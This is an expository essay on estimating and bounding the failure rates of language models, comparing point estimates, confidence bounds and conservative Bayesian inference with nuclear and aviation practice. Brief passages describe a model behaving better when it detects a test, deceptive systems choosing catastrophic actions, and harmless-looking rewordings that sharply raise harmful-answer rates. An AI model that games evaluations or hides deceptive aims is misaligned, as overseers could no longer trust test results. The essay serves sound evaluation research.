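For 520 prompts, p₁ = 0.001 and p₀ = 0.0005, the likelihood ratio is 0.77 if no answer is harmful. Someone who considered the hypotheses equally likely before the test should then lower the probability of the riskier one from 50% to 44%. If one answer is harmful, the likelihood ratio is 1.54 and the probability rises to 61%.

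The same benchmark is much more informative about common failures. When the hypotheses are 1% and 0.5%, a run with no harmful answers lowers the probability of the riskier one from 50% to 7%. Even a run with one harmful answer favours the safer hypothesis, because we would expect about five if the failure probability were 1%.

Kaur uses this formula to derive a floor on p₁, the unacceptable rate. A clean run counts as informative only if it at least halves the odds of the riskier hypothesis. If the acceptable rate is half of p₁, this takes about 1.4/p₁ prompts, so 100,000 prompts are enough only if p₁ is at least 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay needs the odds to fall by a factor of 100, which raises the floor to 9.2 × 10⁻⁵.

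Kaur calls certification below the floor "infeasible in principle" under anything like current budgets. This seems too strong, because the floor depends on an assumed 100,000 prompts. Angell and colleagues drew 3.13 million answers from each of five models, and that many independent samples would lower the floor to 4.4 × 10⁻⁷. Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion would lower it to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The floor, like the 3/n bound, is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The difficulty is the cost of running a large model that many times.

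Kaur then checks the sizes of eight evaluation suites. If a model's failure probability is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of observing no failures below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. If the failure probability is 0.1%, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight is large enough. A model with a 0.1% failure probability would show no failures 59% of the time on AdvBench and 12% of the time on the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions.

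Detecting a difference between two models is even harder. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

These figures depend only on the number of prompts and on failure rates that Kaur assumed. The largest suite, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions, and the smallest, XSTest, contributes 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too often. Neither measures how often a model writes harmful answers, and adding more prompts would not help measure that. Kaur acknowledges this and includes them because developers cite all eight suites as evidence that a model is safe to release.

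### When the samples are not independent

These calculations treat every prompt as an independent draw. Kaur points out that benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases or variations on a template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others.

Suppose the 520 prompts form families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. This leaves the equivalent of 153 independent prompts and raises the bound from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur considers the correction a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. Under that model, the bound is about 1.2%. If all prompts in a family always give the same result, there are only about 21 independent tests and the bound is 13%.

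A test run with no failures can't show whether failures cluster, so the tester can't use it to choose among these bounds and must instead estimate the correlation from other evidence, such as tests of a similar model that fails more often.

A tester can avoid the problem by treating the whole group as one sample, as in the test with long inputs. The 299 flawless inputs contain about 13 million events. If errors were independent, the absence of errors would put the error rate per event below 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. But one bad input might contain 43,700 errors, so without the independence assumption the same data support a bound of only 1% per event, which is more than 43,000 times as high.

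In the Claude 2 test, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts but reported only how many prompts led to a harmful response. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. Kaur notes that the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the four flagged prompts, which suggests that failures cluster strongly by prompt.

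GS and colleagues make their episodes independent by restarting the simulator with fresh random numbers each time, but they suggest starting with a small test and adding episodes only while a certificate still seems achievable. Their plans require 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. A tester who tries these in turn has about an 18% chance, rather than 10%, of accepting a controller that fails in just over 5% of episodes.

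### A more discriminating test

Kaur argues that testers can lower the floor by making the test more discriminating instead of larger. Let q₁ be the chance that a dangerous model gives a harmful answer on a test, and q₀ the chance that an acceptable model does. These replace p₁ and p₀ in the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an expert red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If dangerous models have a failure probability of 0.001 and acceptable ones 0.0005, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts to provide the same evidence. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, even five unsuccessful campaigns have a likelihood ratio of only 0.13. A high success rate against dangerous models therefore doesn't make an unsuccessful campaign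 strong evidence unless the success rate against acceptable models is low.

The arithmetic is right, but the success rates are invented for illustration. To measure q₁, a laboratory has to run the campaign on models it knows are dangerous, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report doing this. Measuring q₀ is even harder. A campaign counts as one trial even if the expert tries a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to the earlier ones. If the model under test behaves better when it detects signs of a test, q₁ is lower for that model than for the reference models.

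Kaur's reply also changes what the test measures. An unsuccessful campaign makes it more likely that the model is acceptable, but it gives no upper bound on p, the failure probability under the stated distribution. A campaign, unlike importance sampling, has no weights to convert its results into an estimate of p. The tester would need a separate argument about how often dangerous and acceptable models fail in ordinary use to infer p from the campaign.

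### Whether a loose bound is a defect

A bound far above p is arguably useful, since it shows how little we have learned from the test. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on controls for AI agents, gives the example of ten trials without a failure, for which the 95% upper bound is 25.9%. The paper stresses that this is the largest failure rate the trials cannot rule out, not a prediction for the next trial. Someone who considered all failure rates equally likely beforehand would give the next trial an 8.3% chance of failing.

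This objection is convincing when the bound is loose because there are too few samples, since ten trials can't rule out a failure rate of 25%. It is also convincing when the tester splits the confidence across several bounds, since guaranteeing nine bounds at once is a stronger claim than guaranteeing one.

A bound can be loose even when the available information would support a tighter one. One cause is a wasteful inequality. The certified reward of −273.5 is a poor measure of what GS and colleagues learned from 10,000 episodes, because a better formula could extract more from the same data. Another cause is approximation in a proof. The verifier has the network's weights and the noise distribution, which together determine p exactly, so the slack comes from shortcuts that keep the calculation feasible. The bound alone doesn't show why it is loose, so a reader also needs to know the method,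 the number of samples, the number of failures and how many claims share the stated confidence.

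## Which number a decision needs

People use test results to make decisions, such as whether to release a network or which of two networks to use. The main argument for point estimates is that these decisions should depend on expected harm, which depends on an average.

### The case for estimates

Suppose a failure would do a known amount of harm. The expected harm from one use is that amount times the chance that this use fails. Nobody knows p exactly, so this chance is an average over the possible values of p, weighted by how strongly the decision-maker believes in each. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, write it as

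Pr[the next use fails] = ∫ p f(p) dp = E(p),

where f(p) describes the belief and E(p) is its mean. Two people with the same mean should make the same decision about a single use, even if one of them is certain of p and the other is very unsure. An upper bound appears nowhere in the formula.

Means can also be added. If a chatbot can fail in 20 ways, the chance that it fails is at most the sum of the 20 means, and close to that sum if the failures are rare and seldom coincide. Upper bounds are harder to add when each hazard has its own test. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and one low bound can make the sum too low. Over 20 bounds, those chances add up to 100%, so the sum carries no guarantee. Allowing each bound only a 0.25% chance of error restores 95% confidence in the sum. But even if none of the 20 failures can ever happen, a million tests per hazard then give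 a total bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

Developers also need to compare models, but two models that pass the same number of tests without a failure get the same upper bound. For training, they need a number that responds to small changes in the weights. The Alignment Research Center proposes a training method that uses such a number. The method represents the inputs with a bell curve, adjusts the curve to maximize the estimated chance of a catastrophe, and then trains the network to lower that estimate.

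The Center also argues that a crude estimate would be enough for its proposal to tell deceptive systems from harmless ones by their failure probabilities. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a harmless system would almost never take one by accident, while a deceptive system would sometimes choose to. If the probability were, say, 10⁻⁴⁰ for the harmless system and 10⁻¹² for the deceptive one, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million and still distinguish them.

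The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ comes from the Center's example, in which a judge flags an action only if 20 internal features are all unusually strong. Each feature is strong on one input in 100, so multiplying the 20 probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰. This assumes that the features are independent, which is least likely to be true of a deceptive system. If a single decision to do harm switches on all 20 features, the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100. A method would have to detect this shared cause inside the network, and the Center reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

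### A sampling estimate is not a belief

Expected harm depends on the mean of one's belief about the failure probability p, but a test produces only an estimate of p. After a million samples with no failures, the estimate is 0, though hardly anyone would conclude that failure is impossible. Someone who initially considered all values of p equally likely would now have a mean of about 10⁻⁶. If a failure costs a billion dollars, the expected cost per use is $1,000 under that belief and $0 under the estimate.

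An unbiased procedure does not fix this, because it is the estimate's average over many runs with p fixed that equals p, whereas expected harm depends on an average over possible values of p after one particular run. In the earlier example with failure modes A and B, a typical run gave an estimate of 10⁻⁸ and no sign of mode B. A decision-maker who thinks there is a 10% chance of an unseen mode as common as B should use a mean failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is 11 times the estimate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes benchmark scores on similar grounds. A score summarizes the observed answers without a model of how they arose, so it does not support conclusions about future ones.

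Ranking models by their estimates is also unreliable, because the model with the lowest estimate is often the one whose p was underestimated the most. Suppose 20 models all have p = 10⁻⁶, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of five in either direction, like those of Wu and Hilton's best method on their largest model. The lowest of the 20 estimates will then usually be about 20 times too low. Training against an estimate makes this worse, since each training step adjusts the weights to lower the estimate, whether or not that lowers p.

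Choosing the model with the lowest bound also favors models that got lucky in testing. The tester can correct for this by dividing the permitted error probability among the 20 models, which only doubles each bound when testing finds no failures. There is no comparable correction for an estimator whose error distribution is unknown.

The argument for estimates therefore justifies using the mean of a well-founded belief about the failure probability. It justifies using a sampling estimate only if there is reason to think the estimate is close to that mean. When developers are only deciding which of two models to study further, a mistake does little harm, so a rough estimate is good enough.

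### The case for bounds

A regulator who sets a maximum failure probability needs to know whether p is below it. Suppose the maximum is 10⁻⁶ and the regulator approves any network whose estimate is lower. If a developer runs 1,000 tests on a network with p = 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times too high, the network has a 90% chance of showing no failures. Its estimate would then be 0, and the regulator would approve it.

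If the regulator requires a 95% upper bound below 10⁻⁶, the same developer gets a bound of 0.003 and fails. To pass, the developer must run about three million tests. A network with p above the threshold passes at most 5% of the time. Unlike a rule based on estimates, which rewards developers for testing less, this rule rewards them for testing more.

That matters because even honest developers want low numbers. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) names complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of arguing that a system is safe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar criticism from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who would rather have the people who write such arguments try to show that the system is unsafe. A bound offers some protection against a lucky test result,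 but none against a developer who discards the runs that went badly. The regulator therefore has to see the test plan before testing and every result afterwards.

Supporters of bounds also argue from the fact that underestimating p does more harm than overestimating it. This argument is stronger when the decision-maker has to rely on someone else's number, and an asymmetric scoring rule cannot replace the guarantee in that case. It is weaker when the decision-maker has a well-founded belief about p, because expected harm already includes the severity of a failure. They can multiply p by a very large harm and have no reason to inflate p as well.

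A bound also comes with a confidence level. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that risk assessment needs a number for the confidence in a claim as well as the claim itself. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise want two judgements from a safety case: how safe the system is and how confident we can be in that assessment. They interpret 95% confidence as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

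### What a bound implies for the mean

Being wrong one time in twenty is a serious matter if the system might then be very dangerous. Suppose someone believes with probability 1−x that p is at most b, and knows nothing else about p. Bishop and colleagues work out how high the mean of that belief could be:

1. The probability 1−x belongs to values of p between 0 and b. The mean is highest if all of it sits at b.
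2. The remaining probability x belongs to values between b and 1. The mean is highest if all of it sits at 1.
3. The mean is then b(1−x) + x, so

E(p) ≤ b + x − bx.

If b is 10⁻⁹ and x is 0.05, the limit is about 0.05. Even though the claim is one failure in a billion uses, it supports an expected failure rate no better than one in twenty. Lowering b to 10⁻¹² would barely change the limit, because nearly all of it comes from the doubt x.

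The problem arose in practice at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the 1990s. The software of its primary protection system was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 10⁻³ would be sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware backup supported a stronger claim. At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident in 10⁻⁴, they could safely treat 10⁻³ as the true value. By the inequality, this requires 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. (After the reactor was licensed, extensive testing supported 10⁻³ at a high confidence level.)

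The objection is less damaging when all the doubt comes from sampling, because one clean run supports a bound at every confidence level. Three billion clean tests give the following results, if we read confidence as belief:

| Confidence | Upper bound on p | Limit on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.05 |
| 99.9% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 |
| 99.9999% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 99.9999999% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ |

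The limit of 0.05 is therefore mostly a result of reporting the bound only at 95% confidence. A reader who knows the number of tests and failures can recalculate the bound at other confidence levels. This reading of confidence is correct for someone who initially considered all values of p equally likely, but it can be wrong for someone with other starting beliefs. The last row also requires the chance that the test itself was flawed to be below one in a billion, which no tester could justify.

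Doubt of that kind does not shrink with more samples. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system that its assessors are 99% sure meets a target of 10⁻⁹. If the claim is wrong, the assessors are certain that p is still no higher than 10⁻³. The chance of an accident on the next use is then at most

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

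which is 10,000 times the target. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong.

Their remedy is a series of fallback claims. Suppose the assessors can also argue that, if p is above 10⁻⁹, it is at most 10⁻⁶ with 99% probability. The limit then falls from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, although the original claim is no stronger. A developer who has already certified a very small bound may gain more from evidence about how large p could be if that bound is wrong than from lowering the bound further.

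### When people use a system many times

The mean of a belief is all that matters for one use. For many uses, it matters whether the harm simply adds up or whether a single failure is already intolerable. Consider two beliefs about a system that people will use 1,000 times:

| Belief | Mean of p | Expected failures | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is certainly 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 37% |
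| p is 1 with probability 0.001, otherwise 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 99.9% |

If each failure costs a small refund, the two systems are equally bad on average. If the first failure would be a catastrophe, the second system is far safer, because it will almost certainly never fail. Neither the mean nor a single upper bound is enough to distinguish such cases. The decision-maker needs the whole distribution of belief about p, which gives E[(1−p)ᵐ] as the chance of m uses without a failure.

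Bishop and colleagues warn that it would be incorrect to replace p in this formula with a limit on the mean. The replacement is conservative, because (1−p)ᵐ is a convex function of p, so its average is at least its value at the mean. But it can be much too pessimistic. For the second system above, it gives a 37% chance of no failure when the true figure is 99.9%.

The calculation is simple for someone who starts with a uniform prior, meaning that all values of p between 0 and 1 are considered equally likely. After n clean tests,

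Pr[no failure in m more uses] = (n+1)/(n+m+1).

After three billion clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next 2.5 billion uses, about a day of ChatGPT traffic in mid-2025, depends greatly on which number goes into the calculation:

| Number used for p | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Sample frequency, 0 | 0% |
| Whole distribution, starting from a uniform prior | 45% |
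| Mean of that distribution, 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 57% |
| 95% upper bound, 10⁻⁹ | 92% |

With a uniform prior, the tester would need about 2.5 trillion clean tests, or 1,000 days' worth of messages, to bring the estimated chance of a failure during one such day down to 0.1%. This is less than the 3,000 days' worth that a 95% bound requires for the same target, but it is still impractical.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives a similar rule for software that runs continuously. If an observer with no prior knowledge sees t₀ hours without a failure, they should assign a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. After a billion hours without a failure, the chance of a second billion is only 50%. An assessor can be much more confident than this after a feasible test only if they were already confident before it. In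 the paper's example, an assessor who wants to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before testing.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, but it is hard to express this knowledge as a full probability distribution without inventing most of the distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that assessors often choose a distribution because it looks plausible or simplifies the mathematics. The conclusion depends heavily on this choice when there are few or no failures, though the choice may not matter when there is plenty of data.

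Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. It works as follows:

1. The assessor states one or a few beliefs, such as "I am 99% sure that p is at most 10⁻⁹".
2. The method considers every prior distribution that agrees with these statements.
3. It updates each of them with the test results by Bayes' rule, which for n clean tests multiplies the weight of each value of p by (1−p)ⁿ and rescales.
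4. It reports the worst answer that any of these distributions gives to the question at hand.

Before any test, the worst distribution puts the doubtful 1% at p = 1, and the mean is limited only by b + x − bx. A single clean test rules out p = 1. The worst case is now a value of p low enough to have plausibly survived the test and high enough to do damage, and it moves down as clean tests accumulate. Applying the formula of Bishop and colleagues to a target of 10⁻⁹ gives these limits on the mean:

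| Prior confidence that p ≤ 10⁻⁹ | No tests | A million clean tests | A billion clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 90% | 0.1 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.04 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.004 × 10⁻⁹ |

With 99% prior confidence, a million clean tests lower the limit from 0.01 to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹. The same tests without the prior belief give a 95% upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Reaching the lower figure therefore requires both the belief and the tests. Even 50% prior confidence gives a limit below one in a million, because a large p would almost certainly have caused a failure during testing.

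The limit never falls below 10⁻⁹, however many tests the system passes, because the worst-case distribution places the confident part of the belief exactly at that value. Bishop and colleagues suggest a way to avoid this floor for assessors who think the system may have no faults. In their example, an assessor is 99% sure that p is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit on the mean is 5.04 × 10⁻⁴. If the assessor is also 90% sure that p is exactly zero, the limit after the same tests is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

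Prior confidence that a network can never fail also lowers the bound on its chance of failing over many uses. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for the worst-case chance that a system survives m more uses. With this formula, an assessor who was 90% sure that a network could never fail, and then saw it pass three billion tests without a failure, can bound the chance of a failure in the next 2.5 billion uses at 2.3%. If the assessor was initially only 50% sure, the bound is 15%.

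It seems hard to justify believing that a large neural network is perfect. Bishop and colleagues think experts could reasonably believe in perfection when a system is simple and engineers have formally verified parts of it. They think experts would be less comfortable saying that a system is too complex to be perfect but extremely unlikely to fail. Only this second belief seems possible for language models, because at temperature 1 a model normally gives every token some probability, so any harmful answer has a probability above zero.

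### How much the prior matters

Salako and Muhammad also show that a uniform prior is less cautious than it looks. With this prior, it takes 4,602 clean tests to be 99% sure that a system will survive 46 more uses. They then keep only the probabilities that the prior gives to three ranges of p: up to 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The worst distribution that agrees with these probabilities requires 46,861 tests. The exact shape of the uniform prior, which few assessors could defend, therefore reduces the required number of tests by a factor of about ten.

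A single failure during the test can reduce the worst-case chance of surviving future uses to zero, however many tests the system passed. This happens when the assessor's only stated belief is that the system may be perfect. The failure proves that it is not, and nothing else the assessor has said rules out a p close to 1. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result is reasonable because the assessor gave no evidence that an imperfect system would be fairly reliable. To avoid it, the assessor must also state a belief about how bad an imperfect system could be, much like the fallback claims of Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini.

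The most pessimistic prior also depends on the question, so the worst prior for the next use is not generally the worst for the next million uses or for an upper bound on p. Assessors who reuse one prior because it seems pessimistic may be too optimistic about some of their claims.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars, whose acceptable rate of fatal accidents may be as low as 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. They extend it to road tests in which some failures occur, because these vehicles do have accidents. They suggest that the prior confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional methods even if the rest of the car depends on machine learning. A filter on a language model might serve the same purpose, but only if it is simple enough to verify and does not fail on the same inputs as the model.

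Most of the disagreement about conservative Bayesian inference is about the source of the prior confidence. One possible source is the record of earlier systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, an observer with no other knowledge should give the next project a probability of success of (n+1)/(n+2). Ten successes out of ten support 92% confidence. Supporting 99% would take 98 out of 98, and the earlier projects would have to be similar to the new one. No such record exists for neural networks with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, since nobody has confirmed that any large one meets that standard.

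Confident claims in older industries have also failed. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini observes that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable are often wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend studying how often such claims were wrong, and by how much, so that assessors can base the doubt x on data.

If the prior confidence is modest, the remaining option is to increase it by using the system. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a system whose assessors are 80% sure that p is at most 10⁻⁵. The worst-case chance of an accident on the next use is about 20% at first, and falls to 10⁻⁴ after 1,000 uses without an accident. This favours releasing a system to a few users before everyone else, as industries with safety-critical products already tend to do. But the early users bear the risk while the evidence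 accumulates, so the approach makes little sense for a failure that could harm the whole world the first time it occurs.

### What nuclear regulators use

Nuclear regulators use both kinds of number, for different questions. The owner of an American nuclear power plant can support a request to change the plant's licensed design or operation with a probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up the frequencies of thousands of possible accident sequences. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the owner compares the mean frequency of reactor core damage, and the change in that mean, with numerical guidelines. The owner calculates this mean from distributions that describe the uncertainty about each input, so it is the mean of a belief, as the formula for expected harm requires, and not a raw sample frequency.

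The mean suits this assessment because so many sequences have to be added up. If analysts used a 95% upper bound for every pump and valve, the total would be far too high, and they could not see which parts of the plant contribute most to the risk. Touzet and colleagues explain that the aim of probabilistic analysis is a realistic estimate, neither too high nor too low.

The mean does not settle the matter by itself. The same guide asks whether a change weakens defence in depth, the principle that several independent layers of protection should stand between a fault and the public. For the balance among those layers, the NRC states that risk results should not be the only basis for the judgement, because some failure mechanisms may be unknown. In its guidance on uncertainty, the NRC pays particular attention to whether uncertainty could change the outcome of the comparison with the guidelines.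 (These rules may soon change. In 2026 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, the ACRS, reviewed a proposed rule that includes alternative acceptance criteria based on risk.)

A different part of nuclear safety analysis uses bounds. Plant designers must show that the reactor would withstand a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a break in a major cooling pipe. They commonly simulate the accident many times with randomly varied inputs and derive a 95/95 limit, a temperature that at least 95% of all possible simulations stay below, with 95% confidence. The highest temperature in 59 runs is such a limit, because the chance that all 59 runs fall among the coolest 95% is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The design passes if this limit is below the temperature that would damage the fuel.

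This is the same calculation as for a test of 59 samples without a failure, and it allows a failure probability of up to 5%. Regulators can accept such a loose bound because it applies only after a pipe has broken, which is rare, and because the simulations often include pessimistic assumptions. A 95/95 limit on a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions would provide much less safety, because people ask billions of such questions a day.

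### What aviation regulators use

The best-known very small target comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system must have a probability below about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that a system that just meets it has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many systems that could fail.

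No manufacturer could show this by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Fixing the faults that appear during testing helps less and less, because the most frequent ones tend to appear first. In one control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70. Evidence from good development methods, formal proofs and redundant versions was also not enough in their analysis, even when combined.

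Regulators responded by letting manufacturers of complex designs base the claim on thorough design and checking instead of statistics. Bishop and colleagues cite AC 25.1309-1 and DO-178C, which both allow this. For software, 10⁻⁹ is a target that engineers use to decide how much care a component needs. Nobody measures it, as an estimate or a bound, before the aircraft flies. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a verbal version of the requirement, under which the failure is "not anticipated to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type".

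The process has a good record. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that the software met its requirements. The accidents came from mistaken requirements, as in the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose design did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor. More samples drawn under the same requirements would have tightened the bound without revealing the fault.

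Aviation also has requirements that apply however unlikely the event is. For example, an aircraft must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed combine guarantees for specific events with probabilities for everything else, and the researchers recommend the same for advanced AI. They acknowledge that the guarantees are the harder part, because engineers can calculate from physical principles how an aircraft climbs on one engine, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a large neural network.

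## Assumptions that neither number covers

Every estimate and bound so far describes the failure probability p for one input distribution, one judge, and one network behaving as it did during the test. People who rely on the result care about failures in use. If the inputs, the judge's accuracy or the network's behaviour differ in use, the estimate and the bound both describe the wrong quantity, and neither the standard error nor the confidence level reflects the difference.

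### When users differ from testers

Let D(s) be the probability of a case s in testing and U(s) its probability in use. Suppose no case is more than L times likelier in use than in testing. With F(s) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure probability in use is

Σ U(s) F(s) ≤ L × Σ D(s) F(s) = L × p.

If b is a 95% upper bound on p, then Lb is a 95% upper bound on the failure probability in use. Multiplying a point estimate by L is less useful because it estimates the worst case rather than the actual failure probability. If the test produced no failures, this estimate is also 0 whatever L is.

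L can be very large. Suppose a jailbreak has a probability of 10⁻⁹ in testing, and then somebody posts it online and it makes up one message in 10,000. L is now at least 100,000, so a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ becomes 0.3. If the jailbreak always works, the original bound is false in use, because the failure probability there is at least 10⁻⁴, about 33 times the bound. If the testing distribution could never have produced the jailbreak, no finite L exists, and b does not limit the failure probability in use.

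Even if 99.9% of messages still follow D, the other 0.1% could be anything, and the network could fail on all of them. The failure probability in use could therefore be slightly above 0.001, however small b is.

A tester who knew U could correct the estimate by weighting each failure by U(s)/D(s), as in importance sampling. But before a release, nobody knows exactly what users will send. Angell and colleagues used fixed lists of prompts that were fairly likely to cause trouble, so that they could check their results by plain sampling. They suggest modeling ordinary users' prompts next, and simulating users' replies to extend the method to whole conversations. Small errors in such a simulator would multiply from turn to turn. If real users are up to twice as likely as the simulator to send a given message at each turn, L can reach 2¹⁰, or 1,024, after ten turns.

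### The effect of rewording a question

Users don't have to attack a model to leave the testing distribution. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Besides the xenophobia question, where a paraphrase raised Llama-3.1-8B's query-risk to 0.28, they published these examples:

| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings | Increase |
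|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 300 million times |
| Same | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 10,000 times |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 | undefined |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 | 200,000 times |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 | 2,250 times |

For the first request, Phi-4's worst rewording replaced "make someone feel inferior" with "belittle". The sizes of the increases are rough, because most of the estimates for the original wordings are too small to check by sampling answers directly. The high estimates are more trustworthy, because they agreed with the results when Angell and colleagues directly sampled answers to the worst rewordings.

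The first row is a problem for bounds as well. Sampling the original wording 10,000 times without a failure gives a very loose bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, but even that is only a fifth of the failure probability for the reworded question.

Testers can protect themselves by including more wordings. If a tester picks one of the 26 versions of the xenophobia question at random for each sample, Llama's failure probability in the test is at least 0.28/26, or about 1.1%, and a few hundred samples would probably reveal a failure. Even if every user chose the worst version, L would be only 26. This covers only the wordings on the list, and users may think of others.

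Older industries usually limit the problem by fixing the conditions of use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Trained pilots operate that aircraft, whereas members of the public use a chatbot for whatever they like. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that safety is meaningful only with respect to an environment, and that the environment of a general-purpose AI model is typically unknown. A developer could restrict a model to one task and block other requests, which would remove many unfamiliar inputs. This restriction would not by itself give a value for L, because users could still send some permitted requests far more often than the testers did.

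### False alarms and missed failures

The calculations up to now took the judge's verdicts at face value. Let p now be the probability of a real failure, m the share of real failures that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The test then measures

p_J = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p),

which is the probability that the judge reports a failure. An unbiased estimate is right on average about p_J, and a 95% bound covers p_J in at least 95% of runs. Whether either says anything about p depends on m and f.

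Suppose a judge catches every failure but flags one harmless output in 10,000. If the true p is 10⁻⁹, a million samples produce about 100 flags. The estimate is about 10⁻⁴, which is 100,000 times too high, and the 95% upper bound is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The bound is valid because p is far below it, but more samples won't bring it below 10⁻⁴. Tests with this judge therefore can't show that a network meets a stricter threshold, even if the network never fails.

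The simplest remedy is for a person to review the flagged outputs. If the reviewer finds that all 100 are harmless, the run is clean and the bound falls to 3 × 10⁻⁶, provided the reviewer never dismisses a real failure. A tester could instead subtract f from the estimate, but would need to know f very precisely. If f is 10⁻⁴ ± 1%, the result is uncertain by 10⁻⁶. Measuring a p of 10⁻⁹ this way would require knowing f to within 10⁻⁹, which would take about 10¹⁴ outputs already known to be harmless.

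Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm but misses 90% of real failures. If p is 10⁻⁵, then p_J is 10⁻⁶. In a million samples the judge flags one output on average, and the typical estimate is ten times too low. The bound reaches 10⁻⁵ only if the judge flags at least five outputs, which happens in 0.4% of runs, so the nominal 95% bound is wrong in the other 99.6%. Drawing more samples makes this worse, because the bound converges to 10⁻⁶.

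If the tester can show that the judge catches at least a share c of real failures, dividing the bound b by c gives a valid bound on p. Here c is 0.1, so the valid bound is ten times b. The tester can measure c by giving the judge known failures. If the judge flags 29 out of 29, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of real failures. The bound b also has 95% confidence, so the two claims hold together with at least 90% confidence.

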